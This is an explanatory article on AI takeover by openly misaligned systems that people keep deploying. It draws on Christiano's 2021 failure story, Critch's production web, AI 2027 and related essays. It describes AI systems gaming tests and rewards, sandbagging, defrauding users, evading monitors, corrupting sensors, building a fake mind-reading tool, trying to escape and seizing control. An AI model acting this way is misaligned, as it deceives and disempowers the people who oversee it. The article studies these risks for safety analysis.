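# AI takeover by openly misaligned systems that people keep deploying

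## What the scenario claims and how it differs from deception

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems with goals that people would reject come to make the most important decisions, and people cannot reverse this. For example, a country's parliament might vote to switch off the programs running its power grid and police, but nobody would be able to do it. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, have written many stories about how a takeover might happen. In most of them, the AI hides its goals until it is strong enough to act against people.

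In a smaller group of stories, the system's misalignment is no secret. People see and admit that it cheats, breaks rules or gathers more access than its work requires. They keep it running because it makes money, because an army depends on it, or because a competitor would run one like it anyway, and by the time they want to stop, they cannot.

### The basic terms

A system is misaligned when it pursues, or behaves as if it pursues, goals that its developers and users did not intend and would not approve of. This definition applies whether or not the system has goals in the sense that a person does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science for governments, gives the example of an early chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail and ruin, which nobody had intended.

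Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error: a scoring rule grades each attempt, and behavior that scores well becomes more frequent. Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way the designers of the task did not intend. A coding program whose score depends on passing a set of tests may, for instance, rewrite the tests so that its broken code passes. (Whether this reveals a misaligned goal or only a badly written scoring rule is a dispute of its own.)

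Power-seeking means gaining access, resources or influence beyond what a task permits, because they are useful for many ends. The idea is that more resources, and freedom from interference, would help with almost any objective, including a dull one. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, caution that the term does not refer to political or economic power in the everyday sense. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that hacks into extra computers to finish a coding task. But he points out that an AI with only ten minutes to finish its code might not have time to get the extra computers and use them, so he expects the worst forms of power-seeking to require some patience.

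Deployment means putting a system to real use, whether by selling a chatbot to the public or by letting an unreleased model write the code for its successor. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) covers the second case. It presents putting AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) in charge of AI research as a way to lose control from inside the company.

### Four claims

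Open misalignment is misalignment whose signs the people able to stop the system have seen and acknowledged, even if they disagree about how serious those signs are. A takeover by this route requires four things to be true:

1. The people who could stop the system see it misbehave.
2. They explain the misbehavior away, patch it, or accept it as a cost.
3. Use of the system, or of its successors, expands.
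4. Stopping becomes impossible, or so costly that nobody does it.

Any of these can fail while the ones before it hold.

The first claim is already true in a modest sense. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports on unexpected or concerning behavior the company had observed in its models over the previous six months. But developers can notice such behavior long after it occurs. A month later, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that OpenAI had rated two further incidents as critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. If either had done irreversible harm in the meantime, nobody would have known of a problem to tolerate, and the first claim would have failed.

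The second claim covers three different responses. Operators may explain misbehavior away by calling it a fluke or blaming an odd user request. They may patch it with a correction that removes one observed misbehavior without showing that its cause is gone, such as a new instruction telling a coding agent to leave the tests alone. Or they may accept the misbehavior, correctly expecting more of it but judging the system worth using anyway.

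Competition is the usual explanation for why people would keep deploying openly misaligned systems. A comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgments of 272 experts, predicts that market forces will push firms to release models even when they understand internally that outsized harms are probable. Another comment in the study predicts that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, because of the backlash from the public and regulators. Both motives are surely real. Expert opinion alone cannot settle which is stronger, and the answer may depend on how large the misbehavior is and how quickly outsiders learn of it.

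Continuing to use a faulty system is different from giving it more to do. A shop could run a rude chatbot for ten years without endangering the world. Bengio and colleagues list three features of a system's surroundings that affect the risk, and these help specify the third claim. They are criticality, or how important the things the system touches are (a power grid matters more than a help desk); access, or the channels through which it can act, such as an internet connection or rented computing power; and permissions, or what its operators have authorized it to do, such as run code or move money. If operators responded to each incident by cutting access and permissions, the third claim would be false even though the system stayed in use. But Bengio and colleagues note that deployers may come under pressure to spend less on such limits when the limits are expensive or slow to develop.

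The fourth claim is ambiguous about whether regaining control is impossible or only extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues count both as loss of control, while *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its classification of incidents on the difference. If a country could still switch off its AI systems, but doing so would mean a year without reliable electricity, a frightened enough government might do it. That country has not suffered a takeover in the strict sense, although its situation may be hard to tell apart from one if no government ever acts. Either kind of loss can happen because a system resists being stopped, by copying itself elsewhere or defending its access. It can also happen when the system doesn't resist, because people have let the older ways of doing the work disappear.

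All four claims must hold, so the scenario as a whole is less probable than any one of them. If, purely for illustration, each claim had an even chance of being true given the previous ones, the scenario's probability would be one in sixteen, or about 6 percent. The probabilities need to be conditional because the claims affect one another. Wider use directly makes stopping harder, so the fourth claim becomes much more likely once the third is true. But visible misbehavior should make people less willing to expand a system's use, and this tension between the first and third claims is the hardest part of the scenario to explain.

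### The deception-centered scenario

The more familiar story also breaks down into four claims:

1. The system is misaligned, but it behaves well whenever people are likely to catch it.
2. Those in charge conclude from its good behavior that it is aligned.
3. Use expands because they trust it.
4. Once the system is strong enough, it acts against people, who can no longer stop it.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) briefly describes the deception scenario, using terms from a method that engineers use to analyze accidents. The AI can tell evaluation from real use, and it conceals its true objective until conditions favor acting on it. The accident happens because the "controller", meaning whoever is responsible for the AI, wrongly believes that tests before release have verified the AI's alignment.

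| | Open misalignment | Deception-centered scenario |
|---|---|---|
| What people know | The system misbehaves, though they may dispute how much it matters | The system passed its tests, so they believe it is aligned |
| Who fails | Managers, officials and customers who could stop it and do not | Testers and monitors whose methods miss the problem |
| What a warning looks like | A series of recorded incidents, each small enough to excuse | Little or nothing until late, perhaps an odd result that nobody can interpret |
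| What would have prevented the outcome | Someone with the authority and the will to halt the system, and limits on rivals who would carry on | A test or inspection that exposed the hidden aim before wide use |

The last row shows the practical difference between the two scenarios. Much technical work on AI safety aims to improve detection through better tests, closer monitoring, and tools for looking inside a model. In the deception scenario, a good enough detector changes the outcome. In the other scenario, people have already detected the misalignment, and a better detector may only add to the list of incidents. It could still help by showing that a seemingly trivial offense was part of something worse, but somebody would then have to act on the finding.

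The two scenarios also assume different things about the systems. A deceptive system must recognize when people are testing it and keep behaving well while it is weak. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies for evidence of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. They rated strategic deception "weakly plausible", a grade that describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. They gave reward hacking the same grade. They rated situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible", because the study with the soundest method found evidence against it and the two studies that found evidence for it could not separate such knowledge from memorized text. Those ratings cover models available up to mid-2025 and are now dated. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, from November 2026, describes models as increasingly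 able to recognize evaluations and to hide misalignment strategically, so the deception scenario is becoming more technically plausible. Open misalignment requires none of these abilities, at least at the start, but it does require people to repeatedly fail to act on evidence they already have.

That human part has received less study. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too fast, complex or opaque for meaningful oversight. Researchers had mostly studied active cases that nobody intended. Uuk and colleagues likewise did not assess the passive and delegated routes. A takeover by openly misaligned systems belongs partly to each category. The systems actively misbehave, but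 they gain power because people under competitive pressure delegate decisions to them, as in passive loss of control.

### Where the scenario fits among others

In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) compared seven takeover stories by other writers and found that three variables were enough to tell them apart.

Speed refers to whether AI capabilities jump suddenly or improve step by step. Number refers to whether one system or many may take over. The remaining variable is the kind of misalignment, which Clarke and Martin call outer or inner. Outer misalignment means the training objective rewards something other than what people want. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human graders that they were right, without making them right more often. Inner misalignment means the system ends up with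 an objective different from the one used in training. In another experiment in the same survey, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

AI takeover stories differ in how fast the takeover happens, how many systems are involved, and what kind of misalignment causes it. In the classic story, a single system rapidly becomes far more intelligent than any human and takes over. Andrew Critch's "Production Web" describes a slow takeover by many systems. Their misalignment is outer misalignment because they are trained to maximize output, and they eventually use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as drinking water.

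Clarke and Martin discuss several other variables, including competitive pressure and the point at which a takeover becomes irreversible. They do not list whether people know about the misalignment, and this cannot be inferred from the three main variables either. For example, the researcher Paul Christiano describes a slow takeover by many systems with inner misalignment, which seek influence but obey early in training because disobedience would get them shut down. The same systems could instead make clumsy grabs for accounts and computing power from the first month, while their operators log each incident and renew the contract. The speed, number of systems and kind of misalignment are the same in both versions, but in the second, people know about the danger. Outer misalignment can also be hidden or known. Systems can fool their human graders without anyone noticing, or society can see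 the danger and continue, as in a story Christiano published in 2021.

If an AI goes from harmless to unstoppable in a week, people hardly have time to see the problem, argue about it and decide to carry on. Slow scenarios leave years for that, but people could also use those years to stop. Comparing slow scenarios, Clarke and Martin conclude that where warning shots (failures that show a larger danger while there is still time to act on it) are more frequent or more severe, competitive pressure probably has to be stronger, or AI progress faster, to explain why nobody fixes the problem in time. Anyone who finds open misalignment plausible must therefore make a fairly strong claim about the pressures on companies and governments.

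### Degrees of openness

"Known" can refer to three degrees of understanding. At the lowest, people see the behavior but take it for an ordinary software fault. At the next, they recognize it as misalignment, meaning that the system is doing something its makers did not intend and that they cannot assume fixing one instance fixes the rest. At the highest, they recognize it as dangerous and expect that the same tendency in a stronger or better-connected system could do serious harm.

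Real cases sit at different points on this scale. Bengio and colleagues are at the middle degree, because they call the threatening chatbot misaligned but add that it is unclear whether such instances foreshadow more harmful behavior. OpenAI reached at least the same degree when it published its reports under the heading of misalignment. The two incidents in Forlini's article come closer to the highest degree because they were rated "critical", but only from the date the company found them. Disclosure is a separate matter. If a company knows of an offense and the public does not, the misalignment is still open in the sense used here, because someone able to stop the system knows about it, even though regulators and customers, who might also have stopped it, do not.

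Why people keep deploying the system depends on how clearly they recognize the danger. Those who see only a software fault have misjudged the evidence, and a convincing demonstration might change their minds. Others recognize the danger but think the benefit is worth the risk, or believe that stopping on their own would achieve nothing, so more evidence would probably not change their decision.

A single system can also be open about small offenses and hide large ones. A coding agent might rewrite tests in plain view of its operators for weeks while concealing that it had copied itself to an outside server. Carlsmith's account of when power-seeking is rational for an AI suggests why this could happen. He compares the AI's best rule-breaking option with its best alternative, considering, among other things, the chance of success and how bad failure would be by the AI's own standards. If operators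 forgive small offenses, the AI loses little when caught and has little reason to hide them. It still has reason to hide an escape attempt, because operators who noticed one would shut it down.

Patches can have a similar effect. Bengio and colleagues report that when developers penalize attempts to evade oversight, the attempts become less frequent but do not disappear, and the model may produce outputs that evade the monitoring instead of doing the task as intended. If an operator sees fewer incidents after a patch, the system may have improved, or its remaining misbehavior may be going undetected. A takeover that began with well-known misbehavior could therefore end with misbehavior that nobody saw. A long record of minor, acknowledged faults might even reassure people that they would have noticed anything worse.

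## Christiano's 2021 story of a society that sees the danger and continues

In April 2021 Paul Christiano, who had earlier run OpenAI's language model alignment team, published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, a short piece of fiction about a society that catches its AI systems committing fraud, fixes each case and carries on until it has lost control. The people in the story are fairly competent. They investigate, regulate and worry, and each decision to continue looks reasonable when they make it (Christiano, 2021).

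### Judging machines by their results

The story opens with an economic boom. Machine learning systems run factories, warehouses and shipping, and help design new factories and the robots inside them. Automated funds pay for the construction. Defense contractors use AI to design drones, and everyone expects automated systems to direct those drones in battle, because people won't be able to follow what is happening. At this stage the world still makes sense to people, and they have strong reasons to go on, since they are making a lot of money and American defense officials fear that falling even a few years behind China would leave the United States irrelevant.

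Then the machines' work becomes too complex for people to check. Engineers can no longer tell why one robot design is better than another, and investors cannot assess arguments that rest on strange predictions about the price of electricity. So people judge the machines by results: investors' accounts grow, customers like the products, and American cities survive in war games.

Developers can train AI systems by rewarding good plans as long as experts can judge the plans. Once nobody can, developers have to carry the plans out, measure what happens and reward the outcomes they like. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to researchers, Christiano (2023) compared this to breeding an organism by looking at how well it does and ignoring how it makes decisions.

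The story then describes three failures. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money, and the client cannot get the money out. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter that doesn't correspond to any revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as corrupted communications make everything there look fine.

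In all three cases the systems did what their training rewarded. The developers had rewarded rising balances, good audits and reassuring reports because these usually go along with wealth, production and safety, but the systems produced them without the wealth, production or safety. This is outer misalignment, in which the training objective itself differs from what people want. Christiano put "outer" in the title to signal his assumption that, in new situations, the machines keep pursuing the objective they were trained on, which is to make things look good to people, rather than some unrelated goal.

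A commenter asked which machines in the story were misaligned, and Christiano replied that all of them were. He counted a machine as misaligned if it does things when it can easily tell that its operators would not want them. The financial adviser, for example, could predict that its client would be furious when it discovered the fraud months later, but bought into the scheme anyway.

### Why the repairs are convincing

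People in the story respond sensibly to these failures. They retrain the advisers with a large penalty for any fraud discovered later. They replace inflated audit figures with the corrected ones and penalize the factory. They check on the city by satellite as well as by radio. Later they audit the auditors and put cameras in their offices, with a hundred other cameras ready if somebody tampers with one. The systems learn that a good early report is worth little if something looks suspicious a year later.

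In a podcast interview, Filan (2021) asked Christiano why people would do something as "transparently silly" as applying a fix that predictably leaves room for catastrophe. Christiano described an employee who cares only about performance reviews but can still do a lot of good work. If the boss reviews them weekly, they may fake that week's numbers. If the boss starts judging them on whether anything looks bad a month later, they stop, because they know the faking would be discovered. Lengthening the review period therefore fixes every problem seen so far. Any remaining problem must be slower or more elaborate than anything on record, and whether such a problem is possible is a hard empirical question, which Christiano thought might remain hard until people were dead.

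In Christiano's story, visible misbehavior does not make people cut back on using AI systems. Each incident ends in a repair that works, so as incidents accumulate, people also see a growing record of successful fixes. Christiano told a commenter that people also kept the misaligned systems because nobody knew of another method that was similarly useful.

As with any patch, a system may have learned only to keep its offenses from being flagged. Christiano said it was very unclear whether training would produce this or good behavior. He applied the same reasoning to an extreme case in which AI systems take over North Korea. If developers then used the takeover as a training example of what not to do, later systems might conclude that anything bad they try has to be bigger. In an earlier essay, *What failure looks like* (2019), he had also pointed out that a society that is good at stopping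 small failures may never get a medium-sized warning shot.

### The last point at which people could stop

As the repairs accumulate, people can no longer understand the economy, and generals no longer understand their own army. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. Academics study machines designed by AI, and they contribute little of their own. Chief executives decide what to delegate, and can sound informed only because AI assistants supply their talking points.

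Many people are scared by now, and Christiano says they could still stop. They understand enough to shut everything down, and could scrap the new factories or leave them idle while experts work out what is going on. But a country that did this alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can produce good forecasts showing this. It would also give up beautiful new homes, excellent products and a feeling, for the first time in a while, that society is improving for everyone. And nobody can say clearly what the harm is as long as things stay on track.

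The military disadvantage of stopping depends on China continuing, since neither country would fall behind the other if both stopped. One commenter asked why, at this point in the story, AI negotiators could not broker an international agreement to halt development, with AI-designed systems to enforce it. Christiano replied that he did not think this was infeasible, and that it might be the easiest way to avoid the failure. This is a large concession, because the story contains good reasons why no country stops alone but no explanation of why the two could not stop together.

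Governments in the story cooperate on smaller things, such as treaties against some of the worst offenses. When it looks as though untraceable drones will steal, kidnap and extort, they build a system of surveillance and bookkeeping that makes somebody liable for every attack. People can tell that these measures work, because nobody is dying, but they cannot tell how. They also strongly prefer measures that don't hurt American competitiveness, which rules out a halt.

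Dependence also makes stopping harder. Christiano gave Filan two reasons why people would struggle to take work back from AI. If AI is the only efficient way to get things done, they have nobody else to give the work to. They may also be unsure whether things are going badly until the systems have seized control of the process for choosing someone else. He imagined 10 billion people living alongside 100 billion AI systems of human ability, nearly all of which would not want the change reversed. An agreement with China could remove the military penalty for stopping, but it would do little about dependence, because people would still need a source of food, power and medicine. An agreement would therefore be worth far more if reached early.

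Warnings also stop being useful. For a time, AI watchdogs can explain why a particular event is part of a growing danger, and people act on the warnings. But a system trained to find scary stories will always find some. Ordinary AI auditors report no problem, while auditors trained to be more skeptical always report one but cannot demonstrate it in a way people would understand. Inspectors who take a factory apart find many robots and components whose purpose they cannot work out.

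The public stops reacting to warnings, which is reasonable given the evidence it has. If a watchdog raises the alarm in 99% of dangerous situations and 99% of safe ones, hearing the alarm should not change a listener's estimate of the danger. Even a believable warning may not come with a remedy. Christiano told Filan that if the only advice is to be scared and perhaps do less, companies and governments will answer that someone else would carry on and do it worse.

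### A seizure that leaves no trace

In the end the machines insert security flaws into the sensors, disrupt communications and destroy cameras too quickly for anyone to notice. They seize the datacenters and replace the training data with data that permanently shows good news. They stop or kill people who try to intervene, and none of this appears in any report.

That sounds a lot like the deception-centered scenario, but here the concealment results from people's earlier fixes. The forecasting systems would have predicted any catastrophe that a camera could record, and people would have prevented it. After years of this, only failures that people cannot see remain.

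The story fits the definition of open misalignment at the beginning, and it fits less well as it goes on. Throughout, people remember that a carelessly trained system will immediately betray its owner for a better score, and the ending does not surprise the experts. But people do not know whether the current, much better monitored systems would still do this, and they cannot see the sabotage under way. Better detection would therefore have helped a great deal in the middle of the story, because the skeptical auditors could not prove that machines were planting flaws in the sensors.

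However, people lose control before the sabotage succeeds. Christiano describes everything as "totally out of our hands" while the sensors are still working, and the seizure makes permanent a loss of control that people had watched happen. His variations on the plot suggest that the takeover need not be concealed. If the systems had some other goal and had done well in training only to gain power, they would not need to corrupt the sensors. They would only have to prevent people from taking back the resources they controlled, and he thought this would usually happen at a somewhat earlier stage. These systems would have hidden their goals, yet people could see their takeover happen, unlike the final seizure by the systems with well-known faults.

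The seizure is also the least convincing step. One commenter asked why a security AI would not expose the plot and collect a large reward. Christiano answered that the plot would need steps that do not look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. These steps might depend on interactions between machines that nobody can follow, or that would cost too much to test. He acknowledged that this part of the story was much more pessimistic than his default expectation.

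Another commenter wondered why all the AI systems seemed to be on the same team. Christiano expected them to compete constantly, as the marketing systems of two burger chains would, but thought that many of them could benefit from a world in which people are deluded. In the 2023 talk he compared this to a human revolt. Each system behaves as long as it expects the others to crush a rebel, but joins a rebellion that looks likely to succeed, perhaps during a war. This helps explain how rival systems could act together, but not how they could do so invisibly, because a revolt that spreads as participants see others joining ought to be visible to people too.

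### How likely Christiano thought it was

The story was not Christiano's main forecast. He wrote that, compared with what he expected, alignment in the story was harder, society was more competent and the outcome was worse, and he placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. He thought it somewhat improbable that systems would keep faithfully to their training objective. He also felt that the pace was a bit fast, at about three years from a slightly weird world to one beyond human control. He thought a much slower version would be significantly less scary because people would have time to solve the problems. He expected people to make more progress than they do in the story, with AI helping on alignment research.

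He also doubted that society would hold together as well as it does in his story. In the messier version he sketched, AI systems commit widespread fraud and theft, people yell at each other, and the means of correcting any of this break down. That version would be a purer case of open misalignment than the main story, because the offenses stay visible to the end.

These doubts count against one specific story more than against the general danger. Any detailed story about the future is improbable, and in 2023 Christiano still put the broader outcomes he was discussing at "tens of percent". In the same talk he predicted that people would not give up language models even if one responded to the prospect of a bad rating by threatening to murder the user's family, though he hoped he was wrong.

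### Competition as the cause

The researcher Andrew Critch had posted several stories a week earlier, and they prompted Christiano to publish his. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) described a "production web" of automated companies. It begins with software that helps managers and soon replaces them. Companies that do not adopt it fall behind. The most automated ones trade mainly with each other, until together they can run without anyone outside the web.

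Critch blamed competitive pressure. He retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves instead of companies bypassing them, and the ending stayed the same. He compared this to friends walking to a restaurant, who all arrive even if one gets distracted and has to catch up, or if different people take the lead. On this view, correcting or closing one company achieves little, because another will take over its role.

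In Critch's story, the web of companies does not have to fool any cameras, and people have plenty of suspicions about it. Board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Lawyers struggle to show harm under antitrust law, which is based on consumer welfare, because consumers are getting cheap goods. In one version, countries with strict rules have to loosen them or lose influence. Some citizens ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments cannot do so without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive. Eventually everyone is certain that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, but by then nobody can stop them.

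Christiano thought Critch had understated the role of misaligned machines. He asked why an AI chief executive that was really on its owners' side wouldn't explain the danger to the board. Critch replied that the board would have told the AI to stop checking in because the meetings slowed the company down, even while wishing that every other board would stop giving its own AI that instruction. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they want is a central example of misalignment.

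This stems from a disagreement between Christiano and Critch about how much it costs to look after people. Christiano thought it cost very little. He imagined someone who saves 95 percent of their income in an economy where the average is 99 percent, and estimated that their share of the world would fall by only about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If wealth compounds in proportion to saving, the loss is nearer a third.) If he is right, competition is dangerous mainly because it pushes people to use misaligned machines. Critch expected small advantages to add up as each company or country loosened control to match the last, until even nearly aligned machines served production in ways that harmed people. Competition matters in both accounts, and in Christiano's story it is the reason no country stops alone.

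### Losing control without a seizure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without AI ever seizing it. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because they need people. Workers receive about 60 percent of American national income, which they spend on things they want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs human police, who might refuse an order. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, those institutions lose a reason to look after people. The paper cites states that can be less responsive to their citizens because they live on oil revenue.

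Society can drift away from what people want even if each AI system follows its instructions and none of them plots or grabs power.

Kulveit and colleagues also ask why people would not notice and stop. They answer that the remedies weaken each other. Voters might use the state to protect jobs, but companies growing rich on AI would spend some of that wealth on shaping policy and public opinion. If the state supported people who had lost their jobs, citizens would depend on a government that no longer needed them. A country could limit AI on its own, but the most powerful economies might then belong to the states with the most disempowered populations. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

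*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* does not describe a separate danger, since its most convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI or leave some humans holding the power. The strength of this objection depends on what "aligned" means. If an aligned AI only has to do what its developer wants and approves of, a world full of aligned systems could still leave most people with little power, because companies and governments would be giving the orders. If it has to protect the interests of humanity as a whole, the danger does result from misalignment.

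Gradual disempowerment differs considerably from Christiano's story on the question of why people keep using systems they know to be misaligned. In his story, a Ponzi scheme, a false audit and the loss of a city each give people an occasion to stop. In a gradual disempowerment, the systems may never do anything their operators would call misbehavior, so people would have to decide to stop while everything was working as ordered.

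## AI 2027 and the decision to keep a suspect AI running

People may have to decide whether to keep running an AI system when the evidence points strongly to misalignment without proving it, unlike in Christiano's story, where nobody disputes that the financial adviser bought into a fraud. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, has two endings that depend on such a decision. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025, after about 25 role-playing exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. They chose 2027 because they then thought it the most likely year for AI to reach general human ability, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

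### What the company learns about Agent-4

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses its AI systems mainly to do AI research. By September 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, is better at this than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

OpenBrain's Spec is a document that sets out the goals and rules its systems should follow. But training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and could distinguish honest answers from merely convincing ones in only a few areas. Agent-4 ends up treating the Spec as a profit-minded chief executive might treat regulations.

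OpenBrain has only indirect evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. An older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks. Noise normally worsens performance, so Agent-4 may have been deliberately doing those tasks badly. Probes that check a model's internal activity for signs of bad behavior also keep flagging thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Researchers who deliberately build misaligned models find that OpenBrain's methods could not reliably detect or remove scheming.

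Each finding has an innocent explanation. The probes are known for false alarms, and noise often produces odd results in AI work. The experiments with deliberately misaligned models show what OpenBrain could miss, but they don't show that Agent-4 is misaligned. Kokotajlo and colleagues say there is "no smoking gun".

The most worried researchers circulate a memo proposing to suspend Agent-4 and have Agent-3 help design a more transparent replacement, even if it is less capable. Company leaders are interested but don't act, because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House, which also fears that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, sets up an Oversight Committee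 of government officials and company leaders.

### The vote

The researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a system that may be working against them. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive. They say that if OpenBrain slows down, America will lose its lead unless it sabotages the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiates a last-minute treaty. The chief executive proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

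Some at OpenBrain argue that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm inside a secure datacenter with Agent-3 watching it. This argument is weak because Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity and Agent-3 cannot understand much of Agent-4's reasoning.

In one version of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down. Only two members have to switch sides to turn one result into the other. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears, but both are also present in the version where the committee votes to continue. The story therefore shows that such a decision could go either way, but it doesn't explain what would determine the outcome.

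Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first version because it seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the second to show how people might most plausibly stay in control from the same starting point. They recommend neither as a plan, but they think the vote to slow down is the better choice.

### How the endings diverge

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain edits the Spec and does some retraining, and the warning signs go away because Agent-4 has become more careful. It designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Weaker models still flag some of its lies, and the safety team writes more urgent memos, which OpenBrain ignores.

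Agent-5 then asks for more autonomy, and the committee agrees because it has already decided that things are probably fine and nothing bad has happened since. China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why America should stop when it is winning. By the end of 2027, people have probably lost their last chance to keep control. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart later strike a secret bargain, and in 2030 the AI they build together kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

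In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee slows down but does not shut Agent-4 off immediately. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that the copies use to communicate, so they have to write to each other in English. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each the same questions about its research. The versions contradict each other. Using a new lie detector trained on lies Agent-4 has already told, the team discovers that Agent-4 learned a great deal about how AI systems work internally and hid this so that it could make the next system loyal to itself. OpenBrain finally shuts Agent-4 down.

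OpenBrain loses its lead by replacing Agent-4. Agent-4 could make AI research 70 times faster, while its replacement, whose reasoning people can read, initially makes it 20 times faster. The President then closes the AI projects of five trailing American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's total from 20 to 50 percent. Humans stay in control, but only a very small group of them. Rodriguez and Cox summarize the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

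OpenBrain gets its proof only because the committee votes to slow down. Some members want conclusive evidence before slowing down, but the company can probably get that evidence only by slowing down. In the version where those members win, the same lies could be discovered, but nobody isolates the AI's copies and questions them.

### What is open and what is hidden

In AI 2027, the committee has heard about the probes and the signs of sabotage before it votes, and newspaper readers know that insiders consider the system out of control. That is enough to count as open misalignment, even though the committee is divided.

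Nobody on the committee knows that Agent-4 intends to build a successor loyal to itself, and the AIs hide more after the committee votes to continue. Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that none appears. It builds a fake tool for reading AI minds, which works in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. By 2028 people are making fun of those who warned about AI, and by 2029 most think that alignment has been solved.

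*AI 2027* begins as a story of known danger and becomes one centered on deception after the committee votes to keep Agent-4 running, which gives the AI time to hide its plans properly. Discovering the danger also takes some luck. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it "very plausible" that nobody would catch a system like Agent-4 at all, in which case there would be no memo and no vote.

### One incident, or many

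Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, considered a case with much stronger evidence in his 2024 essay *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* He argued that a developer might keep using a model even after catching it trying to escape, because a single incident can be explained innocently, the model is very valuable, and rivals are close behind.

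These reasons support each other. A suspect model might have imitated a science fiction plot from its training data or misread an instruction to back up files. A company could withdraw the model without deciding which explanation was right if it were cheap to replace, or spend months investigating if rivals were years behind. A company with neither advantage has a strong motive to accept an innocent explanation, and employees who already feared a takeover will have trouble persuading colleagues who did not.

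Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023) describes how a longer record of incidents could leave people less convinced of the danger. In his story, customer service AIs give false or offensive answers. Companies train them against this, and the problem becomes much rarer. Later, more capable AIs fake research data to make their algorithms look better, and some, told to make money, break into bank accounts and steal it. The companies respond with the same kind of training and again see fewer incidents. But the AIs are learning not to get caught, a danger Christiano's story also describes.

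Karnofsky also describes how companies might use the resulting statistics. In a debate he imagines, someone who wants to build a model ten times larger presents a chart of falling incidents and says that a large enough model should essentially never have one. A worried colleague replies that the AIs may simply have become better at not getting caught. Both explanations predict the same chart, so the chart cannot show which is right. The colleague adds that after about a week of studying an AI that had stolen money, researchers could not really explain why it did so. The person who wants the larger model is more worried that a competitor will get to market first.

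### Would an escape attempt shock governments into acting?

An escape attempt is far easier to understand than a strange result from a noise experiment. It would frighten voters who already dislike AI and make other countries feel threatened, and officials would have little reason to trust the company's explanation. This is a serious objection to Shlegeris, and *AI 2027* gives it some support, because in its scenario a leaked memo that contains no report of an escape attempt is enough to start a political crisis.

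A commenter on Karnofsky's essay made a related point about smaller offenses, arguing that people notice when software fails, that a robbed bank would call the police, and that companies fear lawsuits. Karnofsky answered that events like those in his story could take a few years or less, while good regulation often takes longer. He also expected downsides to become harder to see as the systems improved.

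The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, later published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a story in which the government does act. In this story, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors. One of them, NeuroMorph, sells a model that removes a rarely used safety check from a hospital network's medication software, and four patients die. NeuroMorph finds that the model knew about the risk and told nobody, and withdraws it at once. Congress then funds more safety research and requires AI companies to submit their models for security tests.

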